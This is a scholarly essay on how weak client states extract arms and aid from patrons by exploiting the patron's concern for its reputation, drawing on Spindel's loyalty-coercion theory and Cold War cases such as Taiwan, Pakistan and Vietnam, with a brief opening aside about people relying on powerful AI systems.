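# Reputation and Credibility Concerns as a Source of Client Leverage

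## Patrons, clients and the reputation of a protector

Many states, called clients, depend on a stronger state, their patron, for protection, weapons or aid, and would be in serious trouble without it. Although the patron can walk away and the client cannot, clients have often obtained arms, money and promises that their patrons did not want to give. Client leverage is this ability to obtain more from a patron than it would otherwise give. One source of leverage is the patron's concern for its reputation. Its leaders worry that if they drop the client, other allies may lose faith in them and rivals may grow bolder, and the client can use that worry in bargaining.

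The same question now comes up about artificial intelligence, because people may one day rely on AI systems far more powerful than themselves for protection or resources. Whether they would have this kind of leverage depends partly on whether such a system would care what others concluded from how it treated the people relying on it.

A recent case between states suggests that the weaker side may need little material force. In the summer of 2020 President Donald Trump announced a withdrawal of American troops from Germany. German officials protested, and their ambassador in Washington pointed to Germany's record as a steadfast NATO member. Trump's successor, Joe Biden, then paused the withdrawal. The political scientist Jennifer Spindel (2023), in *Arms for influence?*, argues that the German complaints of poor treatment weighed on the United States, even though the withdrawal posed no immediate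 danger to Germany. The example is suggestive at best, because Biden already cared more about alliances than Trump did and might have stopped the withdrawal without the German protests.

"Client" is a wider term than "ally". *To arm or to ally?* (Yarhi-Milo, Lanoszka and Cooper 2016) studies two goods that patrons provide, written defence pledges and weapons transfers, and the two often go to different countries. In 2015 the United States' thirty-two treaty allies together received only 2 percent of its foreign military financing, while five countries without a defence treaty (Israel, Egypt, Jordan, Pakistan and Iraq) received over 90 percent. With either good, the client fears abandonment, meaning too little help in a crisis, while the patron fears entrapment, meaning that the client will drag it into a war it does not want.

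A patron's most obvious bargaining tool is the threat to leave. Blankenship (2018), in *Promises under Pressure*, finds it puzzling that great powers so often give up this tool by stationing troops abroad, sending visitors and making speeches to convince their allies that they will stay. One possible explanation is that they fear for their reputation.

### Two superpowers and their followers

Much of the evidence comes from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union each had weaker client states and feared losing them to the other. In *The Big Influence of Small Allies* (1971), Robert Keohane counted almost forty countries with defence pacts or close political ties to the United States, in addition to its five major industrial allies. He compared the United States to an elephant yoked to a team of badgers, mice and pigeons, and said that in many cases the small animals had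 been able to lead the elephant.

According to Iain Henry (2022), in *Reliability and Alliance Interdependence*, American leaders often believed that disloyalty to one ally would tempt the others to defect or turn neutral, a belief close to the better-known domino theory. President Lyndon Johnson said that if the enemy drove the United States out of Vietnam, no nation could ever again have the same confidence in American protection.

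### Credibility and reputation

A particular promise can be more or less credible than the reputation of the person making it would suggest. If a friend who has never let anyone down offers to drive you to the airport tomorrow, but you know her car has broken down, you have little reason to rely on her offer. You can probably count on the same offer from a notoriously forgetful friend if he has a ticket for your flight, because he has to get there anyway.

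Credibility is how likely others think an actor is to carry out a particular threat or promise. Reputation is what others believe about the actor's lasting tendencies, based on its past behaviour. The two differ whenever observers have better evidence than the actor's record. For example, people will doubt a reliable friend's promise of a lift if they know her car has broken down. Between states, the better evidence might be an obvious national interest in the outcome. Where observers have nothing better, they may rely mostly on the record.

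In *Reputation and Status as Motives for War*, Dafoe, Renshon and Huth (2014) recommend asking two questions about any reputation someone invokes: what is it for, and in whose eyes? A reputation exists in the minds of observers, so a state can have several at once for the same trait. It also depends on what those observers think the state has committed to do. The paper's example is the Senkaku islands, which Japan holds and China claims. Failing to defend them would do the United States little harm if nobody thought the American guarantee to Japan covered them, but it would be damaging if China, Japan or even countries in Europe thought it did.

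Resolve is the trait scholars have studied most. *Revisiting Reputation* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo 2015) adopts political scientist Jonathan Mercer's definition of resolve as the extent to which a state will risk war to achieve its objectives. It depends on how much the state values the thing in dispute and how much it minds the losses from fighting. Outsiders cannot see either directly, and a state can easily claim more resolve than it has, so they look at what it did before.

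### Resolve, loyalty and reliability

A patron can worry about at least three different reputations, and officials tend to run them together under the single word "credibility".

A state has a reputation for resolve when others expect it to stand firm in confrontations despite the sacrifices involved. The most important audience for this reputation is the state's adversaries, who must decide whether to challenge it and how much to demand. An adversary that expects the state to stand firm should demand less.

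A reputation for loyalty is a reputation for backing allies whatever the issue, and its audience is other allies. In *What Allies Want*, Henry (2020) criticizes scholars for usually treating loyalty as the flip side of resolve and rarely defining it. Drawing on the alliance theorist Glenn Snyder, he defines a loyal state as one that fights for its ally when the treaty requires it and also gives the support on smaller matters that allies come to expect of each other, which Snyder called the "alliance halo".

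Resolve and loyalty can diverge because a promise to fight for somebody else is harder to believe than a promise to fight for oneself. In *Article Review 1063*, a discussion of Henry's work, Simón (2021) recalls the Cold War debate over whether the United States would hesitate to risk Boston for Bonn. A European ally could be quite sure that Americans would defend Boston and still worry that they would not risk it for Bonn.

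Reliability is narrower and more self-interested than loyalty. It is an ally's expectation that the patron will serve that ally's interests, and Henry measures it by how far patron and ally agree on which interests matter and how to pursue them. He imagines a patron with three allies, the third of which starts a war. The first ally thinks the war is reckless and wants the patron to stay out. The second feels threatened by the same enemy and hopes the patron will join. If the patron joins, it is being loyal to the third ally, but it looks reliable to the second and dangerous to the first.

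Henry concludes that reliability is not a reputation in the usual sense, because observers with different interests will never agree on who is reliable. It can still count as one under the looser definition that Dafoe and colleagues use, which allows each observer a separate belief. For bargaining, the label matters less than the difference between reliability and loyalty. A client that accuses its patron of betrayal threatens the patron's reputation for loyalty. If the other allies care mainly about reliability, some may be relieved to see the patron drop a troublesome client, so the threat is weaker than it seems, and a patron that confuses the two will concede more than it needs to.

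Leaders also face an audience at home, which judges them on both resolve and loyalty. Politicians from both American parties criticized the planned withdrawal from Germany; the Republican Mitt Romney called it "a slap in the face at a friend and ally". *"Credibility" and Clients*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative, describes how foreign complaints can feed such arguments. Allied governments say they are worried, American hawks cite the worry as proof that credibility is slipping, and officials hurry to placate the allies. The piece is polemical and examines no case in detail, but the process it describes is plausible, and it means that a client's audience may include voters and legislators in the patron's own country.

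### How the fear becomes leverage

A client can benefit from its patron's concern for reputation only if it can make its abandonment visible. The patron must also believe that others will draw conclusions from the abandonment, and those conclusions must threaten something the patron values.

A patron's treatment of a client affects its reputation only if others see it. Dafoe and colleagues note that a humiliation does much more damage when onlookers know that others saw it too. A patron that quietly trims its aid may lose nothing if the client stays silent, but the client can damage the patron's reputation by complaining to the newspapers or to the patron's other allies. Spindel calls the use of such claims of mistreatment to extract support "loyalty coercion".

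For the client to have leverage, the patron's leaders must also expect onlookers to generalise from its case. If they think everyone can see that the case is unusual, because the client was reckless, say, or had no treaty, its complaints carry little weight, however loud. Leaders who do expect onlookers to generalise see their commitments as connected, and believe that a retreat in Asia would change what governments in Europe expect of them.

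Allies that fear abandonment can look for new partners, make terms with the adversary or, in the extreme, build nuclear weapons. Yarhi-Milo and colleagues add that a state that breaks its commitments finds later alliance treaties harder to negotiate. How much this harms the patron depends on what its allies can do. The Institute for Global Affairs' *Does the Security Assistance the US Provides Really Work?* (2026) corrects the picture of the Cold War as a golden age for clients. Many of America's junior partners then had few other guarantors to turn to and risked abandonment if they refused American demands. Today such partners can credibly threaten to hedge by building ties with a competing power as insurance. By the same reasoning, a patron has less to fear from the doubts of onlookers that have no other protector, although even they can arm themselves or lose interest in helping.

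Jordan in the mid-1960s, one of Spindel's examples, had all three elements. King Hussein felt that he came second to Israel for the Americans, and he often raised the prospect of accepting Soviet weapons when he spoke with American officials. The officials considered Jordan genuinely pro-Western and knew that arming it would complicate their relations with Israel. They still felt they had to arm it, because a refusal would signal to the Soviet Union that Jordan could change sides. Among other things, they worried about a "significant effect on the credibility of our positions". The audience whose reaction they feared was an adversary, and Hussein only had to make sure they kept that reaction in mind.

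Jordan also shows how hard it is to isolate reputation as a cause. The United States did not want to lose Jordan, regardless of how others would see the loss. *The Risks and Rewards of Arms and Influence*, a 2026 University of Chicago dissertation, similarly describes how patrons are typically reluctant to withhold weapons because the client may go to another supplier. Clients may also have military bases or votes at the United Nations to trade. All of these would give a client leverage even if no third party were watching. Reputation accounts only for the additional concessions a patron makes because others are watching.

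Patrons create much of this exposure themselves, because a bare promise to defend another country is hard to believe. By signing a public treaty, a patron stakes its reputation on the promise. Dafoe and colleagues compare this stake to collateral on a loan, since the state will forfeit future benefits if it breaks the promise. The stake helps to deter the adversary, but it also gives the client an argument for more support, and a patron cannot easily strengthen deterrence without giving the client some of this leverage.

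### A belief that need not be true

A client can have this leverage even if the patron is wrong about how onlookers would react, because the patron's leaders act on what they believe. If they are convinced that dropping one client would drive away five others, they will make concessions to keep it, whether or not the five would actually have left.

Scholars disagree sharply over whether states judge one another by past conduct, but hardly anyone disputes that leaders believe they do. Dafoe and colleagues call this the one point on which researchers agree, including sceptics who doubt that observers draw such inferences at all. A sceptic can therefore think a client's warnings about its patron's reputation are baseless and still accept that they influence the patron's leaders.

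Henry's account of the First Taiwan Strait Crisis of 1954–55 comes close to showing such a case. The dispute concerned small islands just off the Chinese mainland that the Nationalist government on Taiwan held. The United States had never publicly promised to defend them. For about seven months, the fear of seeming disloyal to the Nationalists dominated American thinking. Officials worried about how this would look to their other allies, but most of those allies were urging the United States to make the Nationalists withdraw, because they feared a war with China more than American disloyalty.

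The fear may sometimes be justified. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo point out that most sceptics have no good explanation for why so many leaders would believe in reputation if it did not matter. This is a fair challenge but not proof, since whole professions have shared wrong beliefs before.

The distinction between the belief and its truth changes what each side should do. A client needs the patron to keep believing, so it has a motive to exaggerate. The international relations scholar Stephen Walt has suggested that Asian allies got "Uncle Sucker" to carry more of the burden by professing doubts about American resolve. Henry is less sure that this works so easily, because officials in the American documents he examined often questioned allied leaders' motives. A false belief only hurts the patron, and better evidence about what its other allies want could let it avoid the concession. If the belief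 is true, the concession may be worthwhile. A patron whose leaders dismiss such complaints will concede nothing in response, even if the leaders are wrong and the patron later loses other allies.

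## How a weak ally turns the patron's fear into concessions

### The arithmetic of a demand

Suppose that everything a patron gets directly from a client, such as bases, votes and a friendly government in a useful place, is worth w, and that supporting the client costs c. A patron that cared about nothing else would leave once c exceeded w. A patron that worries about its reputation also counts its reputational stake, L, which is the future loss it expects in its relations with others if it abandons this client. L depends on how much those relations are worth, but a bargaining example can take it as given. The patron gets w − c if it stays and −L if it leaves, so it stays as long as c is no more than w + L.

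Suppose w is 4, c is 6 and L is 5. The patron loses c − w = 2 by staying, so it would leave if its reputation were not at stake. But it would lose L = 5 by leaving, so it stays. The client can also ask for extra support. Each extra unit adds 1 to the patron's loss from staying, so at 3 extra units the patron loses 5 whether it stays or leaves. The most the client can demand is therefore w + L − c, which here is 4 + 5 − 6 = 3.

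The client in this example gains before it asks for anything, because 2 of the 5 units of L go towards keeping support that the patron would otherwise have withdrawn. Only the other 3 are available for new demands. Continued aid can therefore be a sign of client leverage, and someone who counted only new concessions would miss it.

The figure of 3 is a maximum, and most clients should expect less. A patron that refuses the extra units but keeps providing the original 6 has not abandoned the client, and it still loses only 2. To increase that loss, the client could threaten to break off the relationship, which would make the patron appear to have driven an ally away. But if the patron's protection is worth 20 to the client, the client would be giving up 20 in a dispute over 3, so the patron would probably not believe the threat.

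The client loses much less by complaining publicly, since it does not have to give up its protection, so the patron has more reason to believe this threat. If public complaints would do the patron 2 units of damage even while its support continues, it should be willing to make concessions worth up to 2 to prevent them. The client still runs some risk because it cannot observe L. If it mistakes a stake of 5 for one of 10, it may hold out for more than the patron will concede and lose the support it already had.

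### Loyal critics

Keohane recommended something close to this in his 1971 article on small allies. As Spindel summarises it, Keohane thought that small allies could take advantage of the American commitment to stopping dominoes from falling. They did best as loyal allies, because they could then criticise the United States and extract resources from it without putting the alliance at risk. In the terms used above, an American leader who expected one loss to bring on others would attach a large L even to an ally whose w was small.

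In *Influencing the United States*, James updates Keohane's list of tactics and sorts them into bargaining, lobbying (including through a diaspora) and building political and institutional bonds. A client with strong supporters in the patron's legislature may get its weapons even if no other ally would notice if the patron withheld them.

Christopher Fettweis, quoted in The American Conservative, thinks that America effectively gives its junior partners control over events because of its concern with credibility. By contrast, Victor Cha argues in a book that Spindel cites that the United States had "near total control" over its Asian allies and used their dependence to increase it. Both descriptions seem too strong as general claims. A client may extract money and weapons up to a limit while the patron keeps the final say on decisions with greater consequences for itself, such as whether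 to recognise the client's enemy.

### Whose complaints carry weight

In the theory of loyalty coercion, Spindel tries to explain when a client can win concessions by claiming mistreatment. Any client can try this if its patron sees its own commitments as connected and a relevant audience is listening, but success depends mostly on the client's record.

At a minimum, a client with a good record does not act against its patron's stated wishes and consults the patron before doing anything that affects the patron's vital interests. A client with a better record supports the patron's policies even when it has little stake in them, or sends troops to the patron's wars. Spindel reasons that an ally can hardly complain of mistreatment if it has itself been uncooperative. Other allies will probably also infer less from how the patron treats a client that misbehaved, which keeps L small.

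The client's rank among the patron's allies also matters. A core ally is one that the patron values for its own sake, usually because they share a culture and a general approach to foreign policy. If the patron neglects a core ally, peripheral allies can expect worse. When American officials considered reducing security assistance to West Germany in the 1960s, they worried that other Europeans would conclude they could not rely on the United States for their long-term defence.

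Israel had a harder time doing this in the same decade. Its leaders often spoke of a "special relationship" with the United States, borrowing the phrase from Anglo-American relations, and American officials noticed that Israel was trying to project the image of an alliance. But the European allies did not take Washington's treatment of Israel as a sign of how it would treat them. They regarded Israel as a junior partner of their own, to which they could sell arms.

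A client can accuse its patron of disloyalty while threatening to go elsewhere. Saudi Arabia did this when it negotiated with Russia over S-400 missile defences. A Saudi official blamed the talks on the Biden administration's "display of disinterest in the region's concerns", which presented them as a response to a grievance when they might otherwise have looked like an ordinary search for a better supplier.

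A patron that faces such accusations can try to persuade the audience that no betrayal has taken place, or it can change the facts, and it often does both. When the United States was cutting military aid in the late 1960s, an American general told Taiwan's military commanders that the reductions were worldwide, so that they would not think Washington had singled them out. If the audience accepts such an explanation, L falls and the client has less to bargain with. If it does not, other clients may also start asking for proof of the patron's interest in them.

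The patron can change the facts by sending visible support, such as weapons, official visits or joint exercises. Spindel thinks weapons are especially useful because a patron can point to a squadron of fighter jets much more easily than to a bank transfer. Such support is more convincing than an explanation, but it gives the client some of what it wanted and may encourage it to complain again.

Spindel also chose arms transfers because she considers them a hard test of her theory. Aircraft need spare parts and maintenance for decades, which should give the supplier a hold over the buyer. A Lockheed Martin executive said that whoever buys an airplane also buys "a political partner". Patrons also have reason to be cautious, since the client may use the weapons in ways they dislike. If clients can extract arms despite this, they can presumably extract other concessions. But the test is less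 demanding than it sounds, because selling weapons brings in money and some people in the patron's country will want the sale whatever other allies think.

### Taiwan

Taiwan in the 1970s is Spindel's successful case. The Nationalist government had signed a defence treaty with the United States in 1954, was firmly anti-communist, and had offered its bases for the American war effort in Vietnam when even Britain was calling on the United States to withdraw. In July 1971 Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, secretly visited Beijing. Nixon followed in 1972, and it became clear that the United States meant to establish relations with the government Taiwan most feared.

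Taiwan's leaders complained to the American embassy that US actions "could not be reconciled with the requirements of alliance and friendship". In September 1974 Premier Chiang Ching-kuo wrote to President Gerald Ford that the friendship between their countries served as a good example to America's other allies in Asia and the Pacific. A newspaper editorial in Taiwan praised God for creating a nation with such a sense of justice as the United States.

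The United States kept supplying Taiwan with weapons. Taiwan asked for a year and a half to build the F-5E fighter under an arrangement with the United States. Secretary of State William Rogers said in August 1971 that it was not a good time to appear to be helping Taiwan produce arms, but Washington approved the request in December 1972, and the first jet left the assembly line in October 1974. In 1976 the United States approved further sales, including anti-submarine rockets, surface-to-air missiles and helicopters, explicitly to maintain Taiwan's confidence. Arms sales rose from $139.4 million in 1977 to $209 million in 1980, although the United States had by then transferred recognition to Beijing and ended the treaty.

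Spindel infers that fear for America's reputation kept these sales going. American officials said in private that they did not want to continue the sales indefinitely. They also knew that the sales irritated Beijing and that Taiwan needed the United States far more than the United States needed Taiwan. On this account, w was low and c was high, so something like L has to explain why the United States did not stop.

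Her best quotation comes from Kissinger, who by 1974 was secretary of state. The Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1974) is the American record of a meeting in Beijing that November, where the Chinese vice premier Deng Xiaoping remarked that the United States still seemed to need Taiwan. Kissinger answered, "No, we do not need Taiwan". Later in the meeting, he said the problem was "the impact internationally of a sudden total reversal of an American position" on friendly countries, and perhaps on unfriendly ones too.

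This is about as direct a statement of a low w and a substantial L as a diplomatic record is likely to contain, but it should be discounted somewhat. Kissinger was negotiating with Taiwan's enemy, so he had an obvious motive to play down the island's value and to blame the delay on something other than attachment to it. He was also discussing recognition and the defence treaty, so applying his words to arms sales requires a further inference.

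Spindel quotes the two remarks as a single statement. They appear together in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Summaries of Kissinger/Teng Discussions*, American officials' digest of the talks, but Kissinger made them at different points in the conversation. Before making either, he had given Deng a domestic reason for moving slowly. He said that a substantial group in the United States had always favoured Taiwan, and that he did not want a senator to do to relations with China what Henry Jackson had tried to do to relations with the Soviet Union.

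Spindel appears to attribute another quotation to the wrong government. She reports that Taiwan's leaders pointed to the European allies as an audience, and cites "Vice Premier Teng", who told Kissinger in October 1975 that European visitors doubted whether the United States would come to Europe's aid. The Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Secretary Kissinger's Visit to China* (1975) shows that the Vice Premier Teng whom Kissinger met that month was Deng Xiaoping, whose name was then often spelled "Teng". If the remark was Deng's, Spindel loses her clearest example of Taiwan invoking Europe. She still has Chiang's letter, but it was much gentler and mentioned only Asia and the Pacific.

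In November 1975, about seven months after the fall of South Vietnam, Kissinger advised Ford that the "abandonment of yet another ally would be unacceptable at this time". Spindel quotes this advice to explain why Washington approved the F-5E in December 1972, but it is not evidence of what officials were thinking three years earlier. It is much better evidence about the sales of 1976.

Even with these corrections, American officials almost certainly feared looking disloyal. A State Department paper of November 1975 said that the United States did not intend to normalise relations with Beijing in a way that would damage its commitments in the eyes of Japan or Western Europe. It is less clear how much Taiwan's complaints contributed to this fear. The department had already warned in November 1970, before Kissinger's first trip to Beijing, against giving the impression that the United States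 was quietly disengaging from Taiwan. Officials who worry without prompting may make concessions even if the client does not coerce them.

Taiwan also failed to get what it wanted most. A State Department history says that Nixon ended the American naval patrol of the Taiwan Strait in 1969 despite Taiwan's vigorous protests. In January 1975 Kissinger advised Ford against specifically reaffirming the defence treaty in a letter to Chiang, according to the State Department's *Move Toward Normalization of Relations, October 1974–July 1975*. The treaty was gone by the end of the decade. The historian Nancy Bernkopf Tucker writes that the urgency in Nixon's White House ensured that Taiwan would suffer for the opening to China.

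This mixture of success and failure is consistent with the bargaining logic. Keeping the treaty and full recognition would have meant giving up the United States' new relationship with Beijing, and Washington's fear for its reputation was apparently not strong enough to justify that. Selling jets was a way to show loyalty with less damage to the relationship. The damage may have been even smaller than Spindel suggests. She cites officials who warned in late 1976 that arms for Taiwan were hardening China's position. But a year earlier, Mao Zedong had told Kissinger that Taiwan was the small issue and the world the big one, and that it was better for the United States to keep the island under control for the time being. When Kissinger listed for Ford the reasons relations with China had cooled, he included the posting of a high-level ambassador to Taiwan but did not mention arms sales.

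### Pakistan

Pakistan also had a defence agreement with the United States, and it too watched Washington court its chief rival, India. In October 1955 Mohammed Ayub Khan, the army chief who later became president, told an American official that the shortage of weapons deliveries meant he "cannot trust the Americans' word". He added that the king of Saudi Arabia had warned him against relying on the Americans, and that the leaders of Iran, Lebanon and Iraq had similar doubts. He said American policies in the region would fail if people came to believe that the United States was treating Pakistan opportunistically.

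This was a more explicit appeal to other audiences than anything Spindel quotes from Taiwan, and it seems to have worried Washington. The following month the State Department told its embassy that it was deeply concerned about relations with Pakistan and about repercussions in other Middle Eastern countries. But Pakistan gained little. The two governments had already scheduled the 1958 deliveries of Sabre jets and M-47 tanks when Ayub complained.

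Ayub turned increasingly to threats. In 1959 he told the French newspaper Le Monde that Pakistan would look to other countries if the United States did not send more arms. He asked for the F-104 Starfighter seven times between 1959 and 1961, when he finally got it. An Indian diplomat called the transfer a way to "pacify an ally angry over unrequited love". Spindel treats Pakistan as a case of failure, but Ayub's persistent complaints and threats seem to have at least partly worked, since he got the Starfighter.

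Relations then got worse. Pakistan signed trade, border and civil aviation agreements with China in 1963 and criticised the American war in Vietnam. The United States decided against a long-term military aid package and imposed an arms embargo when Pakistan and India fought over Kashmir in 1965. In July 1966 a State Department memo concluded that no foreseeable amount of military aid would add much to American leverage over Pakistan. Ayub went to Moscow in October 1967 to open the way for Soviet weapons.

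Spindel argues that Pakistan's dealings with China had ruined its claim to be a loyal ally, so the United States could drop it without alarming anyone else. This is plausible for the 1960s but does not explain 1955, when by Spindel's own account Pakistan was still playing the loyal ally, yet Ayub's appeal brought almost nothing.

### Other explanations for the jets

Congress is the most serious alternative explanation for Taiwan's success. Kissinger had told Deng that he feared a fight in the Senate, and continued arms sales may have helped keep Taiwan's American friends quiet. President Jimmy Carter did not consult Congress before announcing in December 1978 that he would recognise Beijing. The Heritage Foundation's *The China Decision and the Future of Taiwan* (1978) attributed the resulting controversy less to the recognition itself than to how Carter had made the decision and to his apparent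 failure to provide for continued relations with Taiwan. A few months later Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act, which provides for the United States to supply the arms Taiwan needs for self-defence.

Spindel counts the act among the results of loyalty coercion. Some legislators probably worried about how America would look if it dropped Taiwan, and to that extent they were part of the audience that gave Taiwan its leverage. Others may have supported Taiwan out of anti-communism or old friendship, and would have done so even if no other ally had been watching. Spindel does not try to separate these motives and leaves the influence of domestic politics on loyalty coercion to future research.

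Commercial motives are harder to assess, because Spindel presents no evidence about them. Her documents show that diplomats were reluctant to sell, but manufacturers and other parts of the government may have been keen. Deliveries to Taiwan reached $388.6 million in 1983, a year after Washington declared that it would not seek a long-term policy of arms sales. Profit might well explain this growth, but so might the fact that Congress had written the sales into law, or a wish to compensate Taiwan for the loss of its treaty. The sales figures alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

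Taiwan's value as a military base looks like a weaker explanation. Kissinger told Deng that the United States would have no interest in a strategic base there after recognising Beijing, and American troop numbers on the island had already fallen from over 10,000 to about 3,200. But a patron can also arm a client so that the client can defend itself after the patron leaves. Kissinger wanted to avoid signing a document that would soon lead to a military solution, and better-armed forces on Taiwan would have made an early attack less attractive. He may have wanted to avoid an invasion partly because it would have made the American departure look like a betrayal, and he may also have simply preferred that there not be a war.

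The comparison with Pakistan supports Spindel's argument in one respect. She argues that the United States had more strategic interest in Pakistan than in Taiwan because it wanted a friendly state next to China and access to Pakistani territory. If strategic interest alone determined arms transfers, Pakistan should have done better than Taiwan, but it did worse.

But Taiwan and Pakistan also differed in ways other than loyalty. Pakistan fought a war against the country that Washington was courting, which is a reason to stop sending weapons regardless of what anyone else thinks. Taiwan had many supporters in American politics. It was also facing the end of its relationship with Washington, whereas Pakistan in 1955 was asking for faster deliveries within a relationship that nobody planned to end. Onlookers would presumably have found Taiwan's case more alarming.

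Disloyalty has two effects that are hard to separate. When Pakistan drew closer to China, other allies had less reason to expect the same treatment Pakistan received, which lowers L. Pakistan also became less useful to the United States as a partner against China, which lowers w. Either change would reduce what Pakistan could extract, so we cannot tell from its failure which one mattered. Spindel presents the cases as showing that her theory is plausible and calls for a more directly comparative test, which seems the right way to treat them.

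Loyalty explains less when each country is compared with itself over time. Taiwan was as loyal in 1969, when its protests failed to save the naval patrol, as it was in 1975, when Kissinger told Ford that the United States could not be seen to abandon it. Taiwan's position had changed because South Vietnam had fallen, not because of anything Taiwan did, and abandoning Taiwan would have meant abandoning "yet another ally".

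## The domino theory and the belief that commitments stand or fall together

When Kissinger warned Ford in 1975 against abandoning "yet another ally", he assumed that foreign governments kept track of the allies the United States abandoned, and that the fall of South Vietnam had made the next loss more damaging. American officials had reasoned like this for twenty-five years, usually by comparing countries to falling dominoes. The domino theory combines a claim about what happens to a fallen country's neighbours with a claim about what more distant governments will conclude. Officials often made both claims together, but the two give clients very different amounts of leverage.

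### From Czechoslovakia to the row of dominoes

An early statement of the belief appears in *NSC 68* (1950), a secret National Security Council report to President Harry Truman on how to compete with the Soviet Union. It states that "a defeat of free institutions anywhere is a defeat everywhere" and gives the example of Czechoslovakia, where Communists had seized power in 1948. The United States lost little materially, because the country's resources were already at Soviet disposal, but *NSC 68* described the destruction of Czechoslovakia's free institutions as a worse loss. The United States had never promised to defend Czechoslovakia, so this was not yet an argument about broken commitments, but it was a reason to care a great deal about a country of small material importance.

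The domino image came four years later, when the French were close to defeat in Indochina and a reporter asked the president how important the region was. Eisenhower (1954), in *The President's News Conference*, replied that if you knock over the first in a row of dominoes, the last will certainly go over very quickly. He named Burma, Thailand, the Malay Peninsula and Indonesia as countries that might follow. He warned that the world would lose tin, tungsten and rubber, that millions more people would live under dictatorship, and that Japan would be left with only the Communist countries to trade with. He was describing neighbouring countries that mattered for their location and what they contained, and he did not say that allies elsewhere would stop believing American promises.

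By September 1963 President John F. Kennedy was making both arguments. He told an interviewer that if South Vietnam fell, China would have a better position for a guerrilla assault on Malaya, and people in the region would start to think that the future there belonged to China and Communism.

The economist Thomas Schelling worked out the argument about onlookers in *Arms and Influence* (1966). Its chapter "The Art of Commitment" starts from the problem that many territories are not worth a war. When Churchill said the British would fight on the beaches, nobody supposed he had first calculated whether it was worthwhile, but a promise to defend somebody else's territory needs other support to be believed.

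For Schelling, some of that support comes from the connections between commitments. The United States in effect tells the Soviet Union that it has to react in one place because otherwise nobody would believe it would react in another. This interdependence of commitments can make a place worth defending even if the place itself is worth very little. Schelling uses "face" to mean other countries' beliefs about how a country will behave. He distinguishes it from pride and calls it one of the few things worth fighting over. In his view, the United States lost thirty thousand lives in Korea to save face for itself and the United Nations, and the result was worth it.

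Schelling's argument is about what a threat needs in order to work, and he offers little evidence that Soviet leaders actually connected one American commitment with another. Clients can also use the argument. If all of a patron's commitments are connected, even the least valuable client can say that the others depend on how the patron treats it. Schelling noticed that such commitments are hard to drop. He wrote that the United States may have regretted its commitment to Quemoy, one of the Nationalist-held islands off the Chinese coast, when a second crisis broke out there in 1958, but had no graceful way out.

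### What a client can do with each mechanism

In the local mechanism, a fallen country becomes a base for armies, guerrillas or economic pressure against its neighbours. The patron's loss from this belongs in w, the direct value of the client. Suppose a client is worth 1 by itself, and its fall would add 30 percentage points to the chance of losing a neighbour worth 10. The client is then worth 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4 to the patron. A client surrounded by ocean, or by countries the patron does not care about, has no such added value. The added value may also be less than 3 if the patron has a cheaper way to protect the neighbour. If troops in the neighbouring country would remove the extra risk at a cost of 2, the client is worth at most 2 as a barrier.

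In the psychological mechanism, distant observers lose confidence in the patron. This loss is part of L, the reputational stake, and depends little on the client's location. The patron cannot avoid it by falling back and defending the next country, because observers would draw their conclusions from the retreat itself. The client also has some influence over L, because it can remind the patron's other allies of what the patron promised. So a client of no strategic value can still have leverage if its patron believes in the psychological mechanism, especially if the patron has publicly tied its reputation to the client's survival.

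The two mechanisms can overlap. If Thailand's leaders had seen South Vietnam fall, given up on American protection and made terms with Hanoi, a neighbour would have fallen for a psychological reason. But only the psychological mechanism could spread the damage to Japan or West Germany.

### Putting percentages on a war

South Vietnam was close to being such a client. *Reassessment of U.S. Objectives in South Vietnam* (1964), drafted by American officials, called for the country to be independent and non-Communist but did not require it to serve as a Western base or join a Western alliance.

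In March 1965, soon after the first American combat units landed in Vietnam, Assistant Secretary of Defense John McNaughton assigned a weight to each American aim in his draft *Proposed Course of Action re Vietnam* (1965). He gave 70 percent to avoiding a humiliating defeat to "our reputation as a guarantor," 20 percent to keeping South Vietnam and adjacent territory out of Chinese hands, and 10 percent to a better life for the South Vietnamese. He added that helping a friend was not an aim. Reputation therefore accounted for most of the value McNaughton saw in the war, and the local version of the domino theory accounted for at most a fifth.

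He thought the United States had to come out of Vietnam looking like a "good doctor", however badly things went. A doctor can lose a patient and keep a good name if people believe he did everything possible. For the United States, that meant keeping its promises, taking risks and casualties, and hurting the enemy badly. The *Draft of Plan of Action for South Vietnam*, from September 1964, uses the same reasoning when it lists a larger visible American contribution as a way to improve America's image as a trustworthy ally "no matter what the ultimate outcome".

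Someone who believed only in the local mechanism would see no value in a failed attempt to save South Vietnam, because its neighbours would face the same pressure whether or not Americans had died trying to prevent its fall. A patron worried about its reputation may keep supporting a weak client even when it expects to fail, which gives the client a considerable advantage. McNaughton wrote that one risk of sending large numbers of troops was that South Vietnam's government would tend increasingly to "let the US do it". The government could benefit from American concern about reputation without threatening anyone.

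McNaughton also looked for ways to reduce L. If failure became certain, he suggested, the United States could publicise what made South Vietnam a uniquely hopeless case, such as its long, porous borders and the mess the French had left. It could leave after the next coup or anti-American outburst, perhaps after threatening to go unless the government improved. It could also start visible efforts to help other countries. But he thought that an exit negotiated in March 1965 carried an overwhelming risk of humiliation.

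The percentages are one official's judgment in a first draft, not a calculation, and they are not evidence of the weights President Johnson used. McNaughton expressed the concern most bluntly, but it was widespread. According to a commentary on the Famous Trials website about the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war, the word "humiliation" or something like it appears in countless memoranda from the spring and summer of 1965.

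### Pakistan as a message to China

By the late 1960s Pakistan had lost most of its influence in Washington, partly because it had grown close to China. In 1971 that closeness made it valuable again. President Yahya Khan carried messages between Nixon and the Chinese leadership, and Kissinger flew from Pakistan to Beijing for his secret visit. Meanwhile Yahya's army was killing civilians in East Pakistan to suppress a movement for autonomy, and millions of refugees fled to India. American diplomats in Dacca, the eastern capital, formally protested their government's silence.

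India and Pakistan went to war in December. Nixon and Kissinger suspended economic aid to India, sent an aircraft carrier towards the Bay of Bengal and encouraged Jordan and Iran to pass American-made aircraft to Pakistan, although officials had advised them that this was illegal. They did not expect Yahya to keep East Pakistan, but Kissinger feared that India, which had signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that August, would go on to destroy West Pakistan as well. He argued that China would see no value in an American connection if the United States did nothing while a Soviet partner dismembered a friend of both China and the United States.

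By December 1971 Washington and Beijing had other ways to communicate, so Pakistan's usefulness as a messenger explains less of Nixon's support for it than it might seem to. Nixon's personal feelings are harder to dismiss. He liked Yahya and felt he owed him something, and he loathed the Indian prime minister, Indira Gandhi. Still, Nixon and Kissinger talked about China's reaction so often that their concern is hard to see as only an excuse.

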